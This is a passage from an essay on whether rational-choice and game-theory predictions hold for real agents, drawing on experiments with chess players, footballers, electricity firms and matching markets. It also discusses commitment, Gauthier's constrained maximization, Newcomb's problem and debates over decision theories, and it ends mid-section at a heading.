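| Who stops | First player, move 1 | Second, move 2 | First, move 3 | Second, move 4 | First, move 5 | Second, move 6 | Nobody |
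|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First player gets** | $4 | $2 | $16 | $8 | $64 | $32 | $256 |
| **Second player gets** | $1 | $8 | $4 | $32 | $16 | $128 | $64 |

In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) ran the game at tournaments in Spain, where the players knew they were facing other chess players. Of those who moved first, 69 percent stopped at once, including all 26 grandmasters. *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (causal-methods, 2020) uses the same data and reports that 22 of 29 international masters, the next rank down, also stopped at once. Only 7.5 percent of students did.

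*Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2009) repeated the experiment with 206 chess players at two American tournaments. Only 3.9 percent of first movers stopped at once, and none of the 16 grandmasters did.

The American players also played the race to 100, a purer test of backward induction because neither generosity nor beliefs about the opponent matter. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. A player who brings the total to 90 is sure to win, because the opponent must leave it between 91 and 99. The same is true of 80, 70 and so on down to 10, so the second player can always win.

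In 57 percent of pairs, one player reached 10 and made no mistake after that. When players could add any number from 1 to 10, the winning totals became 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89, and only 13 percent of first players opened with 1 and kept the advantage. The reasoning is the same in both versions, but multiples of ten are easier to spot, so even chess players' skill at backward induction depended on how familiar the numbers looked.

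Fifteen players made no mistakes in either race. They had ten chances to stop the centipede game at move 1 and passed every time, so an inability to reason backwards can't explain their choices.

It makes more sense to ask what the players expected each other to do. Compared with stopping, passing leaves a player with half as much money if the other stops next, and four times as much if the other passes and the player then stops. Passing is therefore better on average unless the chance that the other stops next is at least 6/7, or about 86 percent. The American players were right to pass, since those who passed at move 1 earned $44.85 on average, compared with $4 for stopping.

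It isn't clear that stopping was the more profitable choice even in Spain. Eleven international and federation masters passed at move 1. Eight of their opponents stopped at move 2, and in the other three games the master took $16 at move 3. The eleven masters averaged about $5.80. Eleven games are too few to settle the matter, but they are a reason not to assume that the grandmasters who stopped had found the best response to how the other players actually played.

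Palacios-Huerta and Volij attribute their result to the players' confidence in each other's rationality. Their laboratory sessions support this, since chess players stopped less often when matched with students, and students stopped sooner when matched with chess players. Levitt and colleagues suggest that their own subjects were used to cooperating. Tournament players sometimes agree in advance on a draw or a 60–40 split of the prize money, and one grandmaster said he would have stopped against an enemy but was playing a friend. Both explanations could be right if players in the two studies expected different things of their opponents. Neither study measured those expectations, so the contradiction remains unresolved, and knowing only that the players were grandmasters would not have been enough to predict which result would occur.

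### Footballers and penalty kicks

Expertise looks more impressive in penalty kicks. The ball reaches the goal so quickly that the goalkeeper has to choose a side at about the same time as the kicker. Most kickers find it easier to shoot across their body, which is to the left for a right-footed player. This is called the natural side here. In *Professionals play minimax*, Palacios-Huerta (2003) collected 1,417 penalties from professional matches. The table gives the percentage that ended in a goal.

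| | Keeper covers natural side | Keeper covers other side |
|---|---|---|
| **Kick to natural side** | 70% | 93% |
| **Kick to other side** | 95% | 58% |

A kicker or keeper who is predictable gives the other player an advantage. Suppose the kicker chooses the natural side with probability *k*. A keeper who covers that side concedes a goal with probability 0.70*k* + 0.95(1 − *k*), and one who covers the other side concedes with probability 0.93*k* + 0.58(1 − *k*). These two probabilities are equal in equilibrium, which makes *k* 61.5 percent when calculated from unrounded figures. Kickers actually chose the natural side 60 percent of the time. In equilibrium, keepers cover the natural side 58 percent of the time, and they actually did so at that rate.

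Kickers were also about as likely to score on either side, and players' choices did not depend on their previous ones. The second result is unusual because most people switch too often when they try to be random. Mark Walker and John Wooders found in a 2001 study of Grand Slam matches that even tennis professionals do this when choosing where to serve. In *Testing mixed strategies in the field* (2025), junior footballers took penalties repeatedly against the same opponents, and the results were also broadly consistent with equilibrium.

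Footballers can play this way without solving an equation. Keepers notice when a kicker favours one side too much, and coaches pass on what works. *Experientia Docet* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2008) tested whether professionals had acquired a general skill by giving them a card game with the same structure as a penalty kick. They played very close to equilibrium. In another game, with four cards, they played the cards 39.8, 20.0, 19.8 and 20.4 percent of the time, close to the equilibrium proportions of 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent.

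Wooders (2010), in *Does Experience Teach?*, found a pattern that these averages don't show. Professionals who had played a card too often in the first half of the experiment tended to play it too rarely in the second. An opponent who noticed could have exploited this. The students in the original experiment were closer to equilibrium in this respect.

Other professionals did not show the skill either. Levitt, List and Reiley (2009), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, tested players at the World Series of Poker, for whom bluffing at random is essential. In a two-card game where the equilibrium is to play red 67 percent of the time, students played red 61 percent of the time and the poker players 56 percent. Thirty-two people from three American professional football clubs, nearly all of them players, did no better than students in the four-card game.

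To test whether the poker players deviated because they expected their opponents to, the researchers had some of them play against a computer and warned them that it would exploit any departure from correct play. Their choices were still not close to equilibrium. This cost them very little, since they won 49.6 percent of the money in the two-card game and 48.5 percent in the four-card game. None of the twelve footballers who were asked an open question about what the game resembled mentioned penalty kicks. They may well have known how to randomize but not recognized that the game called for it. A forecaster can therefore rely on expertise only in the setting where the expert acquired it.

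### Raising the stakes

In a 1999 review of 74 experiments, Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth found that higher pay improves performance mainly in tasks where extra effort helps. They knew of no replicated study in which higher pay alone had eliminated violations of rationality.

Stakes can have a large effect when people fully understand the choice. In a study published in 2011, Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in villages in north-east India with amounts from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of work. They encouraged proposers to make low offers so that they could see how responders reacted. Responders often refused a low share of a small sum, but they almost never refused one at the highest stakes.

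Higher stakes move behaviour in the ultimatum game towards the textbook prediction, but the responders needn't have become more rational. Someone may give up an hour's wages to punish a greedy proposer but not a month's. The simple model in which responders dislike unequal offers gets this wrong, because it sets the same lowest acceptable share at any stake. To predict behaviour at high stakes, a forecaster has to know how the desire to punish grows with the amount of money, and small-stakes experiments can't show that.

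### Bidding for electricity in Texas

Firms can combine high stakes with expertise, and they can hire people to work out what to do. Outsiders usually find it hard to tell whether firms choose well, because they don't know the firms' costs. The Texas electricity market is an exception. *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions* (Hortaçsu and Puller, 2008) uses detailed data on both the bids and the production costs of its generating firms.

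Most electricity in Texas changed hands under private contracts, and an auction balanced supply and demand at the last minute. Each firm submitted a schedule of how much it would produce at each price. The operator found the price at which supply met demand and paid it for all power offered at or below that price. A firm with electricity to sell earns the most by asking for somewhat more than its cost, since its own offer can raise the price. A small firm can hardly move the price, so it should ask for little more than cost. If it can generate for $30 a unit, asks for $60 and the market settles at $45, it loses $15 of profit on every unit it could have sold.

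Hortaçsu and Puller used past bids and costs to work out the most profitable bid schedule for each firm between September 2001 and January 2003. The firms with the most at stake came close to it. Small firms asked for prices that were far too high, so their plants often stood idle when they could have run at a profit. *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets*, an earlier version of the study, found that collusion, transmission limits and the costs of adjusting output could not explain this.

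In this market, the small firms' mistakes wasted more than the large firms' market power did, although economists usually worry that large firms will use their market power to raise prices.

Bidding badly may have been rational for the small firms once the cost of a trading desk is counted. A good desk costs about the same whether a firm has two generators or thirteen, so a small firm might spend more on one than it would gain from better bids. If so, the proof that a schedule maximizes trading profit is correct but leaves out the cost of finding the schedule. A forecaster who included that cost would predict good bidding only from firms above a certain size.

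Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019), in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, tried to measure sophistication directly by fitting a cognitive hierarchy model to the bids. A firm's size best predicted how many steps ahead it reasoned, and its managers' education also mattered. They compare two firms. One, a former utility, had about 18,000 megawatts of capacity and a trader who had spent years in energy trading. The other, a municipal utility, had about 500 megawatts and a trader who had worked mostly as a system operator. Large firms have both more at stake and more experienced staff, so comparing them with small firms can't fully separate the effects of stakes and skill.

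The model also predicted well on data not used to fit it. When a nuclear plant shut down for two months, firms should have realized that they had more power over the price. Firms that the model rated as sophisticated adjusted their bids accordingly, and the others did not. The model predicted profits during the shutdown better than the assumption that every firm plays a best reply. Competition did little to improve the weaker firms' bidding. Hortaçsu and Puller had estimated that small firms improved by about 10 percent a year, while the 2019 study found no evidence of substantial learning in the market's early years.

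### Clever groups and cooperation

In Texas, the more sophisticated firms were closer to a single known optimum. Intelligence might have a different effect in a game with several equilibria. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos tested this in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019). They gave students an intelligence test based on completing visual patterns and, without telling the students, sorted them into groups with higher and lower scores. Each group then played repeated games among its own members.

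The main game was a prisoner's dilemma with a 75 percent chance of another round. Mutual cooperation gave each player 48 points a round, and mutual defection gave each 25. A player who defected against a cooperator got 50 and left the cooperator with 12. Under the usual comparison between grim trigger and permanent defection, cooperating was worthwhile for anyone who thought the other player was at least 16 percent likely to play grim trigger.

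Both kinds of group started with similar rates of cooperation, but cooperation then rose until it was nearly universal in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the lower-scoring ones. The gap seems to have built up from small differences in how consistently players reciprocated a partner's cooperation. The groups did not differ in this way when the chance of another round was only 50 percent, so the higher scorers weren't simply nicer. Intelligence also mattered less in games without a conflict between immediate gain and later loss.

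The higher scorers moved to a more profitable equilibrium. Permanent defection was also an equilibrium in all of these groups, so finding an equilibrium does not by itself explain why they cooperated. In the guessing game, by contrast, David Gill and Victoria Prowse found in 2016 that people with higher test scores chose numbers closer to the only equilibrium and earned more. The cooperation study had students of similar ability play each other for less than an hour, so it does not show whether a clever person would cooperate among strangers who do not.

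### Telling people the best policy

Many school systems and hospitals assign places by a procedure in which applicants have a simple best policy, and the organizers often tell them what it is. Under deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962, a computer takes each applicant's ranked list and works as follows:

1. Each applicant applies to the first choice on the list.
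2. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to its capacity, and rejects the others.
3. Each rejected applicant applies to the next choice, and programmes compare the new applicants with the ones they were keeping.
4. When there are no more rejections, the provisional places become final.

An applicant can never gain by lying about which programme she prefers, whatever the other applicants do. Suppose Dana prefers a famous hospital to her local one but doubts that the famous one will take her. If she ranks it first and it rejects her, the local hospital considers her exactly as it would have if she had ranked it first, and can drop someone else to make room. Ranking the local hospital first wouldn't help her and could lose her a place at the famous one. Dana therefore doesn't need to guess what the other applicants will do, and there is no equilibrium to select.

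A substantial minority of applicants misreport their preferences anyway. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer studied admissions to graduate psychology programmes in Israel, where applicants could rank the same programme with and without a scholarship. The scholarship had no conditions, yet nearly a fifth of applicants ranked the unfunded place higher or left the funded one off their list. In 2018, Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek gave 1,714 American medical students a similar task for money, immediately after the students had gone through the real match that assigns hospital places, and 23 percent misreported their preferences. These students were highly educated, the real match decided where they would spend several years, and its organizers advise applicants to rank programmes in their true order.

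Many of the mistakes did little harm. Shorrer and Sándor Sóvágó found that at least 10 percent of applicants to Hungarian colleges in 2013 passed up a free chance of a tuition waiver worth thousands of dollars. This became more common in fields where a reform had made the waiver harder to win, so leaving it off the list was less likely to matter. Some applicants may also have had a reason that isn't part of the proof. Bnaya Dreyfuss, Ori Heffetz and Matthew Rabin point out that someone who hates disappointment might avoid ranking a long shot first, to keep their hopes down. A truthful list isn't necessarily the best policy for such a person.

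A better explanation can improve understanding without changing behaviour much. Yannai Gonczarowski, Heffetz and two colleagues compared several explanations of deferred acceptance in a laboratory experiment reported in 2024. Many participants learned to carry out the steps correctly but still didn't see why they should tell the truth. Participants understood this significantly better when they were told that the other applicants' lists and the programmes' priorities determine which places are open to them, that their own list can't change this, and that they will get the open place they ranked highest. On average, though, their behaviour changed only a little. Participants who understood the point very well told the truth at very high rates, but some of them might have done so anyway, so this comparison is weaker evidence of what explanations achieve than the small average effect.

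Changing the procedure can work better than explaining it. In an experiment Shengwu Li published in 2017, groups of four people chose among prizes in order of priority. When they submitted ranked lists and a computer chose for them, 36 percent of games ended differently than they would have if everyone had ranked the prizes truthfully. When they took turns picking from the remaining prizes, the figure was only 7 percent. The best policy was equally simple in both versions, but people who pick in turn don't have to trust an argument about what a computer will do with their list.

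### Accepting an axiom and breaking it

Perhaps people don't act on a proof because they reject one of its premises. Decision theorists derive the rule of maximizing expected payoff from axioms that are supposed to be obvious. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais challenged one of these axioms with choices like these, in which a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the prize.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
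|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| **B** | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| **C** | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| **D** | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is certain, and D to C, because both are unlikely to win and D pays more. No set of payoffs can justify both preferences. The last column adds the same amount to A and B, so preferring A means that 0.11*u*($1 million) is greater than 0.10*u*($5 million) + 0.01*u*($0), where *u* is the payoff from each prize. The last column also adds the same amount to C and D, so preferring D means the opposite. Under the independence axiom, which the statistician Leonard Savage defended, a chooser should ignore any column in which two options are identical. Savage at first preferred A and D, but on reflection he decided that this was a mistake and changed his mind.

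Others are less willing to follow him. Kenneth MacCrimmon reported in 1968 that most of the business executives he interviewed came to accept the axioms after discussing their choices, but they may have been trying to please him. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried to avoid this pressure in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They gave 29 students Allais's problem, then had those who broke the axiom read Savage's argument for it and those who obeyed it read Allais's argument against it. Most of those who had broken the axiom kept to their choices, and violations did not become rarer. With so few students the result is imprecise, but it shows that a clear statement of the argument needn't persuade intelligent people.

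In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck first showed subjects several axioms stated as general rules and asked whether they wanted their own decisions to satisfy each one. The experimenters could use a rule that a subject had accepted to choose a lottery for that person, so the answers had consequences. Subjects accepted the standard axioms about 85 percent of the time, and accepted rules that contradicted those axioms much less often. They then chose among lotteries, and many broke rules they had just accepted.

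When the experimenters pointed out a conflict between subjects' lottery choices and a rule they had accepted, subjects could change the choices, drop the rule or leave both as they were. They changed their choices to fit the rule about half the time, and dropped the rule much less often. This suggests that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. Some subjects may have changed something only because the screen drew attention to the conflict, but that can't explain why they usually changed their choices rather than the rule.

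Slovic and Tversky's students judged an argument against a choice they had already made, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects endorsed a general rule before they saw any case where it might be unwelcome. A forecaster who knows that somebody accepts an axiom knows what that person will probably do if someone points out a violation. But Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects broke the rules when nobody was pointing out violations, and people make most of their choices without such prompting.

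## If a policy is rational to adopt, will an agent carry it out?

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, many subjects who had broken a rule they accepted treated this as a mistake and corrected it. But an agent can also abandon a rational policy without making a mistake, because the best policy to have may require an act that isn't itself the best option.

Suppose Bob is thinking of seizing an island from Ann, who can respond only by starting a war that would ruin them both.

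| | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob leaves the island alone** | 10 | 5 |
| **Bob seizes it and Ann gives way** | 6 | 8 |
| **Bob seizes it and Ann retaliates** | 0 | 0 |

Ann would like to have a policy of retaliating. If Bob believes she has it, he leaves the island alone and she gets 10 instead of 6. But if he seizes the island anyway, she loses 6 by retaliating and gains nothing. Bob can work this out, so he has no reason to believe the threat.

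The game has an equilibrium in which Bob seizes the island and Ann gives way, and another in which he leaves it alone because she would retaliate. Ann's policy of retaliating is a best reply in the second only because she never has to carry it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that a Nash equilibrium requires policies to be best replies only along the path the game actually takes. Reinhard Selten's stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, requires them to be best replies from every point the game could reach. Ann's threat fails this test because her best reply once Bob has seized the island is to give way. Backward induction gives the same result.

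Deterrence can work without certainty on either side. Bob does better to leave the island alone if he thinks the chance of retaliation is more than 3/8. If Ann could bind herself to retaliate, and thought there was a chance *e* that Bob would seize the island anyway, her expected payoff would be 10(1 − *e*), which is more than 6 as long as *e* is below 40 percent. So it can be rational ex ante to adopt a policy that has a substantial chance of ending in disaster.

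### Intending to drink a toxin

The philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a purer example in 1983, which Somers (2010) quotes in *Kavka's toxin puzzle*. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you really intend to drink it the next afternoon. You don't have to drink it, and he pays you in the morning, hours before you would.

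The million dollars gives you an excellent reason to want the intention but no reason to drink, because by the afternoon the money will either have arrived or not. You know tonight that you will see this tomorrow, so you expect not to drink, and it is hard to intend to do something you expect not to do. Kavka also ruled out tricks such as hypnosis or hiring somebody to punish you for not drinking.

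Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, replaces Kavka's perfect test of intentions with a lie detector that sometimes errs. Wapner estimates that real lie detectors are right about 70 to 80 percent of the time. At 80 percent accuracy, someone who sincerely says they intend to drink the toxin can expect $800,000, compared with $200,000 for someone who lies. Wapner still concludes that the course the model recommends is irrational, so the model is no use to a rational player. The calculation shows how much it is worth to intend to drink, but it doesn't enable anyone to form that intention.

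Someone who carries out their decisions without reconsidering them could win the money. To predict who will win, we would need to know which people reconsider, and we can't learn that from the payoffs.

### Machines, reputations and tempers

In his 1960 book on bargaining and conflict, Thomas Schelling argued that a player can gain by giving up options. Ann could install a machine that retaliates automatically, or hand the decision to a general who hates Bob. She could also deposit something worth 7 to her with a third party, on the condition that she loses it if she gives way. Giving way would then be worth −1 to her and retaliating 0, so she would retaliate. The threat would now pass Selten's test because Ann has changed the game. These devices work only if Bob learns of them before he acts, so rivals have a reason to race to commit first.

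Reputation can also make a threat believable. Suppose other rivals may try to seize Ann's other islands. Ann loses 6 by retaliating against Bob but gains 4 for each later rival this deters, so retaliating is worthwhile if it deters at least two. If everyone knows which rival is last, backward induction makes the threat unbelievable again, as in Selten's chain store game, although a small doubt about Ann's motives can restore its credibility.

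The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions can serve as commitment devices. If Ann has a temper and revenge is worth 7 to her, she will want to retaliate when the time comes. Responders who turn down $2 in the ultimatum game may be acting on a similar feeling, and proposers who fear it offer more. An angry agent who carries out a threat is doing what it most wants at that moment, so a forecaster who knows about the anger can predict the act without a theory of commitment. As with Schelling's devices, a temper deters only people who know about it. Frank thought people often would know, because feelings show in faces and voices and are hard to fake.

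General rules can work as commitments too. An army that always follows the Geneva Conventions on prisoners gives enemy soldiers less reason to fight to the end. *Rule Rationality* (Heller and Winter, 2015) illustrates the idea with two equally likely games. In both, two cooperators get 9 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a cooperator who meets a defector gets 0. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 9.5 in one game, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma, and 8.5 in the other.

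Players who consider each game separately defect in the prisoner's dilemma, so they average at most 5. Suppose each player can adopt a rule of ignoring the difference between the games, and can see whether the other has adopted it. Under this rule, defecting against a cooperator yields 9 on average, the same as cooperating. Both can therefore cooperate every time and average 9, as long as each would defect if the other hadn't adopted the rule. If the players can't see each other's rules, one who secretly tells the games apart gains half a point in the prisoner's dilemma. According to Heller and Winter, the only equilibria are then those in which players choose the best act in each game.

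### Gauthier's harvest

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that rational people could keep their word without such devices. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, retells a story from David Hume about two farmers who would both do better harvesting together than alone. In his version, Gauthier is one of the farmers. His crops ripen first, and his neighbour will help only if she expects him to help her later. But he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, and he doesn't care about her. Once she has helped him, helping her would take effort and bring him no benefit. She knows this, so they both harvest alone.

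Gauthier supposes that he is a poor liar and his neighbour a good judge of sincerity, so only a sincere assurance will persuade her. To give one, he must believe that he will have sufficient reason to help her when the time comes. He concludes that reasons can't depend only on an act's later consequences. Giving the assurance and keeping it is the best whole course of action he can choose, and he takes this as his reason to help. Breaking a sincere assurance would be better still, but he can't plan to do that, because an assurance he plans to break isn't sincere.

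An objector might accept this reason when Gauthier gives the assurance but say that the burden of helping outweighs it at harvest time. Gauthier replies that somebody who foresees this change can't give the assurance sincerely. But he concedes that because people deliberate at different times, no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on them will always make one's life go as well as possible.

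A failed threat is a harder case. Keeping his word leaves Gauthier better off than harvesting alone would have, but retaliating leaves Ann with 0, and she would have had 6 without the threat. Gauthier defended carrying out failed threats in 1984 but later changed his mind for this reason.

### When does it pay to be trustworthy?

Gauthier (1986) had made a more general case for such behaviour in *Morals by Agreement*. A straightforward maximizer always chooses the act with the highest expected payoff. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people it expects to cooperate, even when defecting would give it a higher payoff, and defects against everyone else. If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, two constrained maximizers in a prisoner's dilemma get 3 each, and any other pair gets 1 each. Constrained maximizers then do better than straightforward ones as long as they have another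 constrained maximizer to cooperate with.

Real people can only partly see each other's dispositions. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in a population, and *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward maximizer for a cooperator and is exploited. Otherwise, both players defect and get 1 each.

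Successful recognition gains a constrained maximizer 2, and being wrong about a defector loses it 1. It can therefore expect

1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.

A straightforward maximizer gains 4 whenever it exploits somebody, so it can expect

1 + 4*rq*.

The constrained maximizer does at least as well if 2*rp* ≥ (1 − *r*)*q* + 4*rq*. This simplifies to

*p*/*q* ≥ (1 + 3*r*)/(2*r*).

| Share of constrained maximizers | *p*/*q* must be at least |
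|---|---|
| **1%** | 51.5 |
| **10%** | 6.5 |
| **50%** | 2.5 |
| **Nearly 100%** | 2 |

If *k* stands for *p*/*q*, the condition becomes *r* ≥ 1/(2*k* − 3). The same formula gives the condition for choosing grim trigger in a repeated game, where *k* is the expected number of rounds. When recognition is five times as likely as exploitation, constrained maximization is rational to adopt if at least one person in seven practises it. If successful dispositions spread, constrained maximization will take over when its starting share is above one in seven and die out when it is below. The argument therefore leaves two stable outcomes, even if we accept everything Gauthier assumes.

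Strangers also probably can't recognise each other well enough. In an experiment published in 1993, Frank and two colleagues let people talk in groups of three for half an hour, then had them play a prisoner's dilemma in private and predict each other's choices. About 80 percent of those expected to cooperate did so, and more than half of those expected to defect defected, compared with about a quarter of all subjects who defected. The predictions were clearly better than chance, but these figures imply that subjects took about 90 percent of cooperators for cooperators, and about 60 percent of defectors too. Two cooperators would then recognise each other about 80 percent of the time, which makes *p*/*q* only about 1.3. With the payoffs used here, constrained maximization wouldn't be the better policy at any *r*. Old friends and business partners may well recognise each other better than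 these subjects did.

### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, points out that two constrained maximizers might each wait for the other to cooperate, even if they recognize each other perfectly. Each cooperates if it expects the other to, but knowing this about each other doesn't tell either of them what to expect. They could instead agree to cooperate with any constrained maximizer, but if a constrained maximizer is just somebody who cooperates with constrained maximizers, the definition is circular. One suggested repair is to look for a separate trait, such as being willing to return a favour once the other person has cooperated.

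Mintoff also questions Gauthier's assumption that other people's dispositions are fixed. If they are rational too, they choose their dispositions for the same reasons, and *r* depends on what they choose. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, likewise argues that Gauthier's argument may apply only to a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers.

Many critics accept that it can be rational to have the disposition but deny that this makes it rational to act on it. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer affect him. It is rational for him to take the drug even though what he then does is irrational. Similarly, becoming a constrained maximizer could be rational even if cooperating afterwards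 is a mistake. Anyone who could change dispositions at will would also have a reason to change back as soon as the other person had cooperated.

To predict what the man will do, we have to know whether he took the drug and how long it lasts, but we don't have to decide whether his behaviour is rational. Gauthier's farmer is harder to predict because nothing stops him from reconsidering after his neighbour has helped. The argument for keeping his word would hold him to it only if he still found it convincing then.

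Computer programs can avoid this problem if they can't rewrite themselves. In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) held a tournament between programmed players in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and the moral players outperformed the amoral ones. Danielson also proposed reciprocal cooperation as a rival to constrained maximization. A reciprocal cooperator cooperates only with players who would cooperate if it did and defect if it didn't. Unlike a constrained maximizer, it exploits players who cooperate unconditionally.

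The table shows what the row player earns if each program can read the other.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Constrained maximizer | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Always defects** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Constrained maximizer** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Reciprocal cooperation never does worse than constrained maximization, and it does better against unconditional cooperators. By Gauthier's test, it is the better disposition, although it is less like ordinary morality. Its advantage disappears once there are no unconditional cooperators left to exploit. Unconditional cooperators could then drift back into a population of constrained maximizers, where they earn the same payoff of 3 as everyone else, and reciprocal cooperators could profit again.

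If two programs can read each other, and one tries to match the other's move while the other tries to do the opposite, they can simulate each other forever without choosing anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Danielson wrote approximations to both dispositions that cooperate with copies of themselves, but his constrained maximizer can't play coherently against every possible program.

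### Newcomb's problem

The same question arises without a promise or threat in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted you would take both.

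If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what you should expect to happen given that you do it, so it recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory considers only what the act would cause. It recommends taking both boxes, because the money is already in place and taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the boxes contain.

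The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself has the same structure. Your copy will do whatever you do, so cooperating is a sign that you will get 3 and defecting is a sign that you will get 1. But you can't influence the copy, and whatever it does, you get more by defecting. Hofstadter's argument that his twenty friends should all cooperate resembles the case for taking one box.

Under some newer theories, including updateless and functional decision theory, an agent should choose policies instead of acts. Roughly, it should follow the policy that would have been best to have, given that others can predict it. An agent that does this takes one box, drinks the toxin and helps its neighbour with the harvest. If it really follows its theory, it needs no machine or temper to keep it to a policy.

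The philosopher William MacAskill's bomb example shows how demanding it can be to carry out a policy. You must take the left or right box, and taking the right one costs $100. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases has put a bomb in the left box if it predicted that you would take the right one. You can see the bomb in the left box. Functional decision theory still recommends taking that box and dying, because a policy of taking the left box saves $100 in nearly every case. It would be rash to predict that a person would do this, even one who had endorsed the theory beforehand.

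### Would success select for these theories?

Defenders of taking one box often ask people who take both why they aren't rich. The philosopher David Lewis replied in 1981 that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that people who take both boxes never had a million dollars on offer. That may settle what is rational, but if agents who choose policies usually leave with a million and causal decision theorists with a thousand, competition might still make the policy-choosers more common.

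DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, challenges the prediction about competition. A causal decision theorist who expects to face the predictor in Newcomb's problem can commit in advance to taking one box. Causal decision theory recommends this commitment because it causes the predictor to fill the box. This agent also gets the million, so success in the problem need not select for agents with a different theory. The agent can still follow causal decision theory wherever it had no chance to commit.

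A commenter, interstice, asked whether this concedes the point, since competition seems to favour behaving like a policy-chooser if causal decision theorists have to commit to doing so. DiGiovanni answered that competition favours this behaviour only where a commitment influences what others predict or do. Elsewhere it can leave the agent worse off, and competition should select against it.

Their main example was counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100, and on heads it gives you $10,000 if it predicts you would have paid on tails. Interstice argued that a causal decision theorist would either commit beforehand to paying or end up with fewer resources than an agent who pays anyway. DiGiovanni replied that in the intended example, the agent had no opportunity to commit before being asked for money.

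Interstice has the better argument about this example, if the predictor can tell which agents would pay and does reward them. Competition favors agents with better average results across both outcomes of the coin toss. Agents who pay gain $4,950 on average, while those who never committed and don't pay get nothing. An agent who has just lost the toss is worse off for paying, but other agents with the same disposition have won. DiGiovanni is right, though, that paying is a pure loss when nobody rewards agents they predict would pay.

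Another commenter, Chris_Leong, thought that if causal decision theorists often turn themselves into policy-choosers, then causal decision theory has fairly been called outcompeted. DiGiovanni compared this to calling people non-consequentialists because they follow strict rules for the sake of the consequences. The dispute is partly about labels, but the two kinds of agent can also behave differently. Suppose a predictor examines an agent on Monday, and the agent first thinks about commitments on Tuesday. Causal decision theory gives the agent a reason to commit to taking one box for later predictions, but not for Monday's, which it can no longer change. An agent who chooses policies takes one box whenever the prediction was made. A third commenter, Vladimir_Nesov, doubted that real agents would start out as causal decision theorists, since an agent may have had no clear theory before adopting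 one.

How much competition favours policy-choosers therefore depends on how often others predict an agent's behaviour before it can commit, and reward it based on that prediction. DiGiovanni thinks such situations are rarer than people claim. In one supposed everyday example, a job candidate's demeanour reveals whether they will be bold in the interview. Causal decision theory also recommends resolving beforehand to be bold, because doing so makes the candidate look confident. Nor is a new theory needed to explain cooperation between programs that can read each other's code. A causal decision theorist can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects, and two copies of this program will cooperate. DiGiovanni adds that some reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a program by rewarding it for its results, produce the kind of behaviour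 causal decision theory recommends, even in problems resembling Newcomb's.

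## Do strategically clever agents settle on the same policy?

Two copies of one program can cooperate because each can see that the other is a copy. Agents with different origins won't be copies, but there is a good case that they will still act alike if they reason well enough. Engineers in different countries build similar bridges because bad designs fall down. Strategic reasoning could converge in the same way, as better reasoners notice what is wrong with inferior methods and drop them. Good reasoners should also be able to foresee each other's choices, and they have a strong motive to do so, because a fight over a pie leaves both sides with less than some division they could have agreed on. If both foresee the fight, neither has an obvious reason to let it happen.

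Pearce found a gap in this argument while working on rationalizable policies. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes in *Taboo “equilibrium”*, Pearce considers a player who predicts what someone else will do by imagining himself in that person's position. This method works only if exactly one choice is rational for that person, and Pearce complains that theorists assume this instead of deriving it. A player who tries the method in the demand game finds three rational choices.

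Agents that can bind themselves, and can read each other's commitments, have the best chance of closing this gap.

### Programs that read each other

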